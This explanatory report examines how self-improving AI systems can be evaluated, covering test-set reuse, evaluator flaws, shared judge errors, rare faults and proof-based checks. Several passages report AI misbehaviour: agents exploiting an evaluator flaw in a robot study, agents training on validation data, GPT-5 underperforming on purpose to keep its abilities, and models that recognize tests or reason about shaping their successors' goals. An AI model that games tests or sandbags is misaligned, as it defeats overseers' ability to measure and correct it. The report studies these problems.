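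Among the common methods, the one that edits one of the four best systems had the highest rate of false promotions, at 20.7%. A larger test set of 10,000 examples helped less than one might expect, as 71 of best-of-K's 426 promotions were still false. REUSE made no false promotions with either test set.

REUSE prevents false promotions by limiting how much information the language model gets from the test set. The model builds up a draft using a separate development set of 20,000 examples, which it can consult without limit. When the draft looks clearly better than the incumbent on that set, REUSE compares the two on the test set. It takes only the examples where their results differ and calculates the probability that fair coin flips would give the draft at least as many wins. It then reports to the model only whether the draft was promoted.

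The model receives only these decisions, so its next candidate can depend on the test set only through them. In principle, one could work out in advance which candidate the model would submit after every possible sequence of decisions. The full list of these candidates is long, but it does not depend on the test set, so the searcher can divide the error budget among them in the usual way.

To do this, REUSE counts the possible histories. If there have been *p* promotions in the *t* − 1 rounds before the current one, and each round tested *K* candidates, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) ways to choose the rounds with promotions and *K*^*p* ways to choose the winners. (C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.) Each comparison then gets an error budget of

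δ = α/[*t*(*t* + 1)(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) C(*t* − 1, *p*) *K*^(*p*+1)],

where α is the budget for the whole run, here 5%. The factors involving *t* and *p* make the budgets of all possible comparisons add up to no more than α. With at least 95% probability, every promotion in the run is therefore a real improvement.

The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

Δ_min = √(2*d* ln(2/δ)/*n*).

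In the experiment, REUSE submitted one draft at a time, so *K* was 1 and *t* counted only the rounds that used the test set. If the draft and the incumbent differ on 10% of 2,000 examples, the smallest gain the first test can detect is about 2.3 points. By the fourth test, after two promotions, δ has fallen to 0.007% and the smallest detectable gain has risen to 3.2 points. With 10,000 examples, the smallest detectable gains on the first and fourth tests are 1.0 and 1.4 points.

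If REUSE had instead tested eight candidates in every round, the number of possible histories would have grown far larger. By round 100, after five promotions, it could have detected only gains above about 6.9 points with 2,000 examples. The method therefore works best when it uses the test set rarely, for large steps. In ten additional runs, it used the test set about four times per run. In the main experiment, its promotions brought an average real gain of 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 for best-of-K.

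Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of rules that promote any candidate above a threshold, the threshold must rise as promotions accumulate. If it rises too slowly, a searcher can almost certainly force a false promotion.

Most of REUSE's advantage over the other strict method seems to come from how it uses the development set, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks in the table. The other method, which divides 5% equally among 1,600 comparisons, gained only 2.35 points with 2,000 examples because most changes of one or two settings are too small to pass such a strict test. REUSE avoided this by combining small changes in a draft before testing them. When the researchers removed the draft and had REUSE test one candidate every round, it made only one promotion per run, compared with 1.3 for the other method.

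In another trial, the researchers weakened the screening on the development set. REUSE rejected all nine worthless candidates that reached the final test and promoted 47 good ones. A version that skipped the final test wrongly promoted six candidates, though its final systems were about as good as REUSE's.

### What false promotions cost

The final gain is the result that most favors a fast and careless search. Best-of-K promoted 75 useless or harmful changes and still finished with a real gain of 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. Four unusually good runs, which gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, also raised the REUSE average. The other 26 runs averaged about 6.5.

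Best-of-K did so well because four fifths of its promotions were real improvements and the false ones did little damage, the worst of them lowering performance by 0.89 points. It could also keep many small improvements that REUSE could not distinguish from noise. Its final systems scored well on the test set partly by luck, but that luck inflated their total gain by only 0.43 points. Someone who wanted only a better forest classifier would have lost nothing by choosing Best-of-K, the simpler method.

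False promotions are much more dangerous when real improvements are scarce. Suppose a system is so well tuned that every candidate is really 0.2 points worse than the incumbent. Each round tests eight candidates on 500 new tasks, and each candidate's result differs from the incumbent's on 10% of them. On average, the best of the eight will look 1.8 points better than the incumbent, and the search will promote a candidate in 99% of rounds. After 100 rounds the system will have lost about 20 points, and a faster search will lose them sooner. Reusing the same tasks would slow the decline, because each candidate would have to beat the incumbent's lucky score, but the measured score would keep rising while the system got worse.

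The harm from a false result also depends on what happens after a change is promoted. In the forest experiment, a bad change could be replaced in the next round, but a company that starts a three-month training run because of a false result loses three months.

The language model in that experiment also stayed the same throughout, so a false promotion could make the forest classifier worse but could not weaken the system that proposed the next change. In a runaway process, a false promotion could weaken that system too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fast search can tolerate false promotions, which supports the relative claim, but it provides little evidence about the absolute one.

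### Do reused benchmarks mislead in practice?

Researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, so there is plenty of evidence on how much this misleads them, and most of it is reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled images that had guided research for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested existing models on the new images.

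Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. A 1-point lead on the old test corresponded to a lead of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and they could almost restore the original ImageNet scores by choosing the easiest images.

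Competitions on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, provide a cleaner test because the organizers hold back data of the same kind from the start. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard while they work, but the held-back data determines the final rankings. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of a hundred such competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting (fitting a model to the quirks of the test data). According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the public rankings predicted the final rankings very well.

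More recently, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against reuse in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 small models on five benchmarks and used test scores to choose their settings, which raised average scores by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When they tuned every model this way, the best model on each benchmark stayed the same, and only two pairs of models with adjacent ranks swapped places. But when they tuned only one model at a time this way, 18 of 40 models overtook a rival they should have lost to.

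The two pairs that changed places differed by only 0.3 and 0.14 points. Reusing a test therefore does little harm when the differences between systems are large, but a search that has already found the large improvements is left with candidates this close together. Fregonara and colleagues drew the settings at random, 30 at a time, and warn that a method that learns from earlier results could overfit more.

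Searches for good settings also go wrong fairly often even with ordinary validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing between versions of a model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalyzed a large number of these searches. In about 40% of them, the search at least once replaced a setting with one that scored better but was really worse, though the damage was usually mild.

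*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found little overfitting by AI agents, even though learning from earlier results might be expected to increase it. Agents running on Claude Opus developed models for eight datasets, ranging from census records to language modeling. They tried up to several hundred versions and saw a validation score for each. On all eight datasets, the validation scores stayed close to the scores on held-out data throughout the search.

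Bertran and colleagues think this is because good methods have short descriptions. They had a model summarize each improved method in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but not the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A 32-token summary can name a network design and a few settings, but it is too short to record the quirks of thousands of examples.

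The agents also did just as well when they learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. With such limited feedback, the researchers could calculate an upper limit on overfitting by counting the possible histories of this feedback, much as REUSE does. For 50 attempts with up to seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories. With 5,000 validation examples, the final score should be within 4.7 points of the true value, with 95% confidence. In the five tasks they checked, the actual gap was at most 1.9 points.

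The result depends on what the agents can see and what they are told to do. When the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score by any means, the agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. New agents working from short summaries could not reproduce these false gains, so researchers can also use the summaries to detect them.

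Noise in scoring can sometimes look like overfitting. Earlier AI agents had done worse in Kaggle contests when they searched for longer. Choosing their final entries by the true test scores would have raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, traced the problem to unreliable scoring. For example, different candidates were scored on different random splits of the data, so a poor one could survive because it got an easy split. Their system, developed at Meta, scores all candidates on the same hidden examples and keeps other examples for the final choice. With this change, longer searches helped, and the system's average rank rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72.

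These findings are consistent with the forest experiment, where the final score was also nearly right even though a fifth of the individual promotions were false. Reused benchmarks seem fairly reliable for measuring large differences and total progress, but much less reliable for judging whether one small change helped.

The simplest safeguard is to test a system on tasks that were not used to choose its changes, but researchers who study self-improving systems often skip it. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of self-described recursive self-improvement and found that only 60% reported results on such tasks. In one robotics study, the system's changes repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task they were meant to improve.

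### An error budget for a lifetime

REUSE controls errors over one run with one test set. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar protection over the whole lifetime of a self-modifying system. It uses a statistical test instead of the proof that the original Gödel machine would require, which leaves a small risk of error.

The system can use any method to propose and screen changes. Once it has chosen a candidate, it freezes the candidate, sets aside part of its error budget, and compares the candidate with the incumbent on newly sampled tasks. If the candidate passes, it replaces the incumbent. The test uses up that part of the budget whatever the result. For example, attempt number *k* might get 5%/[*k*(*k* + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts the system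 makes.

Wu and colleagues give a number of tasks that is always sufficient:

*n* > (2/μ²)(√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

Here μ is the true gain, α is the error budget for this attempt, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the gain. For a 1-point gain, a 5% error budget and a 20% chance of missing the gain, the formula gives about 180,000 tasks. The earlier formula gave 6,200 because it assumed that the two systems differ on only 10% of tasks and used a bell-curve approximation. The larger number is enough even if they differ on every task.

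In one of the experiments, a program had to choose among seven settings for calculating the area under a curve. When it adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks, it adopted at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the statistical test, it adopted no such changes in any run, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. But the test needed 8.9 times as many task comparisons.

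Testing each candidate at the ordinary 5% level, without a lifetime budget, also prevented every error in this experiment, gave the same final result and used slightly fewer resources. In a set of simulated searches, the lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved accepting changes that had no effect, and the systems ended up worse because it also rejected a larger number of useful changes.

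Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a small image classifier. The first candidate scored 11.7 points higher on development images and 11.9 points higher on 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool, so the system adopted it. The next candidate scored 0.4 points higher on the development images but showed no gain on the fresh draws, so the system kept the first. Each of these final tests took about half a minute, while all the training took about four hours. A careful test can therefore take very little time when a system needs only a moment for each task, but OSWorld's tasks take 40 minutes each.

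The guarantee holds only if no candidate can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining budget. It also becomes harder to satisfy over time. Wu and colleagues prove that if the error budgets add up to a fixed total and each test can provide only a limited amount of evidence, the expected number of adopted changes is finite. To keep improving indefinitely under the same guarantee, a system would have to keep enlarging its tests.

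This growth stays modest for a long time. Detecting a 1-point gain when the systems differ on 10% of tasks takes about 7,800 tasks on the first attempt and about 38,000 on the thousandth. The size of the gains matters more. If they have shrunk to a tenth of a point by the thousandth attempt, detecting one takes 3.8 million tasks.

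## What do tests miss even when their scores are exact?

Unlimited test tasks would eliminate sampling noise and give every candidate an exact score. The search could still go wrong, because the score measures only what the test covers. For example, a coding benchmark counts how many checks a program passes, but the team wants software that works for its users.

### When the score becomes the target

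Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. In a search, a candidate can score highly because it is good or because it has some other feature that the evaluator rewards, so picking the highest scorer selects for both.

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator and gets a perfect score, although its ability is average. All the others get scores that match their abilities, which follow a bell curve.

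| Candidates tested | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Winner's average real gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0 |

The search does best with about 1,000 candidates. Testing more than that makes the winner worse, and adding test tasks doesn't help because the scores are already exact. A flaw that adds a few believable points could be more dangerous than one that produces a perfect score, because a perfect score might make someone suspicious.

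*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) shows how a search can find such a flaw. In the study, AI agents rewrote the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds. Changes to the robot's skills had to pass tests in simulation, including replays of recorded failures and comparisons with the old version on new scenes. Changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at its main task, which was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge.

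For much of the run, the evaluator counted a target as reachable if it was inside a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agents' code began parking the robot exactly at that limit. Hundreds of recorded successes were within a millimeter of it, but the arm could not reach the target in the grasps that followed. Wang does not consider this cheating, since the agents did what the evaluator rewarded. People made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests, memory and instructions, about twice the number of agent changes that were accepted.

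The tests also measured parts of a task with about 15 steps. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds 3.5% of the time, and raising one step to 90% increases this only to 4.0%. If another step always fails, the whole task still fails. One of the agents' changes to the robot's grasp performed better in repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, yet no task succeeded in the next five rounds. This was a single long run without a control group, so it does not show how common such failures are.

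Chen and colleagues found 24 studies in their census of self-improving systems in which gains on the search's own measure carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. One system for reading heart recordings cut its error rate on the search's own data from 39.6% to 21.3% in three rounds, but its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third.

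Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, only 26 reported results in a form that could reveal such a gap, and 22 of those had one. The true proportion may be lower, because researchers have more reason to report both measures when the two differ. Some of the gaps involved a rival method or a variant rather than the system the researchers proposed.

Scientific research is even harder to score. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) points out that a coding agent's developers can run a test suite, whereas nobody has a program that measures whether "the science got better." A program might correctly calculate accuracy on the wrong part of the data. It would pass every software test, but the scientific result would be invalid.

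### Gains that cost something elsewhere

If one version of a program is better at chess and another is better at poker, exact scores in both games will not settle which is the better program. Such trade-offs do occur in practice. Yampolskiy wrote that "no change is strictly an improvement" because every gain comes with a loss somewhere else, but this is too strong as a general rule, since a version that gives the same answers in half the time is better.

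*RSI-Env* (2026) describes agents that tried to improve themselves without seeing any benchmark scores. One agent aimed to improve its knowledge. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 82% to 88%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. For an agent with a more general goal, the GPQA Diamond score rose to 73.2% and the SimpleQA score fell to 77.2%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so noise may explain part of these differences.

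If the first agent's scores were exact, its change would be worth making only for someone who valued a point on the factual test more than twice as much as a point on the science test. More test data can't determine how much each ability is worth.

A team could instead reject any candidate that gets worse at anything the team measures. But if a typical change has a 10% chance of harming each of 20 measured abilities, independently of the others, only 12% of candidates will pass. The rule also wouldn't protect abilities that nobody measures.

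### Candidates better than their tester

A system that keeps improving itself will have to evaluate successors more capable than it is. Yampolskiy considered testing intelligence above the tester's own level an unsolved problem. The problem hardly arises for some kinds of work. For example, a weak chess player can find out which of two programs is stronger by having them play each other.

The problem is more serious when the evaluator grades against its own answers. Suppose a judge solves 80% of a set of problems correctly and accepts only answers that match its own. A candidate that solves every problem scores 80%, while one that copies all the judge's answers, including the mistakes, scores 100%. A search using this judge would select the copy over the better candidate.

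Work with no answer key, such as choosing a research direction, is even harder to test. Yampolskiy also cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who asked how a system could evaluate changes to its own top-level parts when it has no higher part to judge them. People can judge those parts from outside, but only if they understand what the parts should do.

### Errors that build up

Yampolskiy compared bugs in a self-improving program to mutations in living things. A bug that does no harm is hard to detect, so the next version inherits it. Over many generations such bugs could accumulate until the system malfunctions, breaks down or misjudges its own successors.

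The trouble could come suddenly, partly because two bugs that are harmless on their own may do harm together. Ten bugs form 45 pairs and 100 bugs form 4,950, so ten times as many bugs create 110 times as many pairs that might be harmful.

Coding agents already build on their own undetected mistakes. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to software in stages and checked each stage with tests the agents couldn't see. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents did not notice the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5 tested about as much after a failed stage (15.0% of its actions) as after a successful one (15.3%).

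Bugs don't necessarily accumulate forever, because developers also find and remove them. If each version adds five hidden bugs and developers remove a tenth of the existing ones, the total levels off at about 50. Training a new model from scratch also discards any faults in the old weights, though the company will usually keep much of its code, data and tests. A fast search increases the number of hidden bugs if it adds them faster without also finding them faster.

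### Rare faults

A fault that occurs once in a million uses will probably not appear in a test of a few thousand tasks. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a one-in-a-million fault takes about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. A team that then fixes the fault has a new version, and may have to start counting again.

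At 40 minutes per trial, three million trials would take one copy of an AI system about 228 years, but 10,000 copies could finish in just over eight days, which human testers could not match.

However, the trials have to vary as much as real use does. Suppose the copies run the same 1,000 situations 3,000 times each. These runs are good evidence about faults that occur at random, but a fault that depends on the situation could still affect about three real situations in 1,000. Wang's simulator started each task from the same four arrangements and always behaved the same way. The fridge runs were identical for more than a dozen rounds, so repeating them provided no new information.

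*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a program for building other software that passed all the tests its AI developers had written. When the researchers tried it on real projects, it could at first build little beyond a simple C program. They found several missing features, which took about another week to fix. These faults were not rare in real use, but the tests did not include the situations that exposed them.

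### Delayed faults

Some faults appear only after a system has run for a long time. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that the units controlling the Boeing 787's generators would shut down after 248 days of continuous power, because a software counter would overflow. Testing 1,000 aircraft for a month each would add up to more than 80 years of operation without revealing this fault. If a shutdown had been equally likely at any moment, the same test would have been as informative as running one aircraft for 80 years. Short tests of many copies can therefore replace one long test only if the chance of failure does not depend on how long a system has been running.

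An AI agent could develop a delayed fault through its memory. In Wang's experiment, the system sometimes recorded requests for new models as failed attempts, although nobody had tried the models. Agents that later read these records declined to make the requests again. An agent with an empty memory would not have had this problem.

A simulation can shorten the wait if it speeds up the AI's surroundings along with the AI. At 50 times normal speed, six months of operation would pass in less than four days. But it must include whatever causes the fault. A simulation that left out the Boeing counter would never have shown the problem, although an engineer who knew about the counter could have set it forward and found the problem in seconds.

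A fault can also appear later because the rest of the system changes. In round 36, one of Wang's agents found a method for locating the top shelf. The method passed every test and worked well at first, but it became unreliable after the robot's programs and viewpoints changed. A longer test of the round-36 system might not have revealed this, because those changes had not happened yet.

### Judges that share the candidate's mistakes

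Many searches use a language model as the evaluator. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own judgements. The model answered grade-school math problems, judged its answers without an answer key, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. After training, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but when Zhou checked them against a key withheld from the model, only about 20% were correct, the same as before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge did not become more lenient.

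The judge's acceptance rate exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − *A*)*F* − *AM*,

where *A* is the accuracy, *F* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *M* is the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap can never be larger than 1 − *A*. At 20% accuracy it could reach 80 points, but at 90% accuracy it could not exceed 10.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could do so, it got 76% to 88% of the problems right, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The main result is therefore an extreme case, but it could apply to problems that even strong models usually get wrong.

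Zhou had models from three companies judge the answers and accepted an answer only if all three judged it correct. This panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. It would have accepted 47% if the judges had made their mistakes independently, so shared mistakes explain only part of the failure. The rest came from the judges being individually poor, since each accepted between 57% and 92% of the wrong answers.

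An agent that writes its own tests can make the same mistake in the program and in the test. In *FeatureArc*, passing its own tests was only weak evidence that an agent's program worked. When an agent's final tests passed, its program also passed the hidden tests in only 52.7% of stages. When different attempts at the same stage had different outcomes, the success rate was 52.9% if the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% if they failed.

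*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) asked four models to write tests from a specification, without seeing any program. The researchers ran these tests on a correct program written by people and on wrong programs for the same request. The correct program passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites, depending on the model. The suites rejected 13% to 84% of the wrong programs, and those by Claude Fable 5 rejected the fewest. These rejection rates are uncertain because they come from only 7 to 20 software projects per model.

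A program and its check can also share errors in scientific work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts to write engineering simulations. In 71 of them, the program and the calculation the agent used to check it contained the same error or unverified assumption. In another case, an agent calculating how far an object would move allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a program that always answered zero would have passed.

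More tests do not help if they all rest on the same assumption. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a checker for repairs to Django, a web framework. The checker wrongly rejected repairs in certain files. The agent tested the checker on valid repairs, but none were in those files, so the checker seemed to work. Similarly, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling coding agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change their results.

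Self-testing is still useful when it finds an error. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents and found that about 93% of the errors they reported in their own work were real. But the agents missed many others and repaired only about half of the real errors they found. A model can also overrate its own work without making the same mistake twice. In Epoch AI's tests, models preferred their own output to better human work.

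### Changes to goals

A self-modification might change a system's goals as well as its abilities, and ability scores may not reveal the change in goals. Suppose one coding agent aims to write correct programs and another aims to satisfy its reviewer. If the reviewer catches every mistake, both agents have reason to write the same programs and will get the same scores. They will behave differently only where the reviewer misses mistakes.

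Developers test behavior directly, for example by giving a model a chance to deceive someone. A model that recognizes such a test may behave well only because it is being watched, or may score worse on purpose. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed so that its abilities would not be removed and it could use them for a long-term goal.

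Apollo Research also tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it recognized tests more often. The AI newsletter Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

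Suppose 1% of candidates have acquired a harmful goal, and a test catches 90% of those that don't recognize they are being tested. If none of them recognize the test, a candidate that passes has only a 0.1% chance of having the goal. If 80% of the harmful candidates recognize the test and behave well, the test catches only 18% of them, and a candidate that passes has a 0.8% chance, barely below the original 1%. Over 100 promotions with these odds, the chance of adopting at least one harmful candidate would be 56%, compared with 10% if none recognized the test.

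A model can recognize a test without having bad goals or even understanding what its testers want. OpenAI describes how a model could recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. In one experimental training run, the model's reasoning about its situation became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested.

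Some models also consider how their behavior will affect later versions. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a LessWrong post, notes that some models describe these successors as future versions of themselves. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned this way unprompted during training. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. In a self-improving system, a candidate that reasons this way could choose its test answers to influence which changes the search adopts.

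### What the remedies leave uncovered

Held-out tests make it harder for a system to optimize for the score. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if a coding agent can run the checker while it works, a passing score does not show that it built what the user asked for. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research in which leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden ones that combined several features. Some of their programs had memorized the test inputs. But hiding a test doesn't correct a mistake in what it measures. One of the tasks used to test changes made by Wang's agents was hidden from them, but the evaluator's error about what the robot could reach would have affected hidden tasks too.

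Independent judges can find mistakes that the original tests missed. *Who Verifies the Builder?* argues for separating the agent that writes a program from whatever approves it. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), five AI systems examined 20,375 programs that had passed the official tests for programming problems, and found bugs in at least 906. The systems had a reference solution for each problem, which a team building something new would usually lack.

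A judge from another company is not necessarily independent. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a shared bias:

measured gain = true gain + *λB*.

Here *B* is how much the search has increased the first judge's bias in the system's favor, and *λ* is the share of that bias the second judge also has. If a system has really improved by 2 points, *B* is 10 and *λ* is 0.6, the second judge's score will rise by 8 points. Estimating *λ* requires a trusted reference, such as an answer key or a panel of experts, and open-ended work often has none.

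Changing how a judge works can help more than changing which model does the judging. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only asked to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before considering the candidate's. Committing first works best when each problem has one short answer, and it can penalize a candidate that solves problems the judge cannot.

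Varied tests cover more of the situations in which a fault could appear, and they make it harder for a candidate to exploit one flaw in the evaluator. AI systems can generate many more such tests than people can. But the tests may still leave out situations that neither people nor AI thought of, and running them takes more computing. A candidate with a harmful goal may also recognize them as tests if they all look artificial in the same way.

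Staged release exposes a system to real situations while limiting how many people a fault can harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organizations first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. If the first users gave a new system 100,000 tasks a day, ruling out a one-in-a-million fault would take 30 days without a failure. This assumes that users notice every failure and that their tasks resemble everyone else's. A fault that takes six months to develop would not appear sooner, however many tasks users gave the system.

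Waiting until public release to test a model may also be too late in a self-improving process, because the company can use the model to help develop its successor before any customer uses it. OpenAI now requires models like GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. If such an evaluation misses a fault, the company can withdraw the model after discovering it, but it would also have to find and check everything the model contributed to its successor.

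## Can proof replace testing?

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input a program could receive and every moment of its operation, and it has no sampling noise. An AI system that proved each change beneficial before adopting it would never adopt one that didn't help, as long as the assumptions behind its proofs were true.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) works this idea out in full. A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program, while the other searches for proofs. The process has four steps.

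1. The designer gives the machine a set of axioms, statements that its proofs may take for granted. They describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function, which is usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
2. The proof searcher generates programs that would rewrite the machine, along with possible proofs about them.
3. It continues until it proves that running one of these programs now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software alone and searching further.
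4. The machine runs that program, which may change anything, including the proof searcher.

For the comparison in the third step, the proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search, which might turn up a better rewrite. It also has to account for how the change affects later self-modifications. Schmidhuber concludes that if the machine's axioms are consistent, every rewrite it makes is the best available given those axioms. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement under the old one.

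Proofs could also save time. If the value of a behavior depends on what happens over the rest of the machine's lifetime, testing one behavior takes all the remaining time and leaves none to test another. With a proof, the machine can predict the outcome without waiting for it.

The first difficulty is finding the proofs. Schmidhuber's searcher runs many short proof-writing programs and gives each a share of time equal to its assumed probability. With ten possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions might have a probability of 10⁻³⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10³³ steps, or about 30 million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. A designer could shorten the search by starting with better guesses at these probabilities, which a language model trained on proofs can now supply.

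An AI system that made better guesses would still need to test them, because the effects of useful changes to learned systems can rarely be deduced. To prove that adding computer code to the training data helps, the system would have to work out how billions of weights will change and what the resulting model will do. Nobody knows a general way to do this faster than training the model.

Schmidhuber allowed for such cases. His Gödel machine can record an observation as a theorem, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output, and it can prove that an experiment is worth doing. A Gödel machine that worked on language models would therefore probably spend much of its time testing. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber later co-authored with Wang and colleagues, approximates the ideal self-improver with measurements instead of proofs.

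A proof is also useful only if its axioms describe the world correctly. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine can prove that it should leave now, even before it has planned the route. If the shops have closed early for a holiday, the trip is wasted even though the proof is valid. The axioms could instead say that the shops are probably open, but someone has to choose the probability. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that proofs about goals in the outside world depend on such arbitrary assumptions. Even learning from experience assumes that the machine's memory is reliable.

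### Rice's theorem

Some writers on AI risk argue that proof cannot work even in principle, because of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs have a property of behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a gate, a program that must accept or reject every proposed change. In its example, the incumbent outputs 0, and a candidate that outputs 1 is an improvement. One candidate runs the gate's code on itself. If the gate accepts it, the candidate outputs 0 and is no better than the incumbent. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has turned down an improvement. Every gate therefore gets at least one case wrong. Moser and colleagues show that choosing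 at random doesn't help, even if the gate may be wrong up to a third of the time. The problem also remains if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals.

But accepting a bad change is worse than rejecting a good one. A gate that accepts only changes it can prove beneficial will lose this improvement, but it will never accept a bad change. The Gödel machine works this way, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that it must pass up improvements it can't prove beneficial. The theorem rules out a gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else, but human research teams don't have such a gate either.

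Rice's theorem also doesn't stop a designer from proving a property of a program built to be checked. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a program that only counts from 1 to 10 clearly will. Engineers who need a guarantee can write programs in a form that makes proofs easy and reject any change that lacks a proof. How much they lose by doing this depends on how many useful changes it excludes. It would currently exclude almost all useful changes to the weights of a large model.

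Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can also be right every time if it has a finite list of candidates and runs each for a fixed number of steps, but it is then right only about the score within those steps. They construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls. For example, each version might do slightly better in the first 1,000 steps and much worse afterwards.

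### Trusting a successor

A different theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, creates a problem when a successor will also act on its own proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove the action safe in a proof system T, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules. It is deciding whether to build a smarter successor that also acts only when it can prove safety in T.

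1. The agent can't predict the successor's actions in detail, because it would then already be as smart as the successor. It has to reason about them in general terms.
2. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe.
3. To conclude that those actions will be safe, it must also prove, in T, that whatever T proves safe really is safe.
4. Löb's theorem prevents this. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system that trusts itself about a statement can immediately prove that statement. T can therefore prove "if T proves this action safe, it is safe" only for actions that it can already prove safe.

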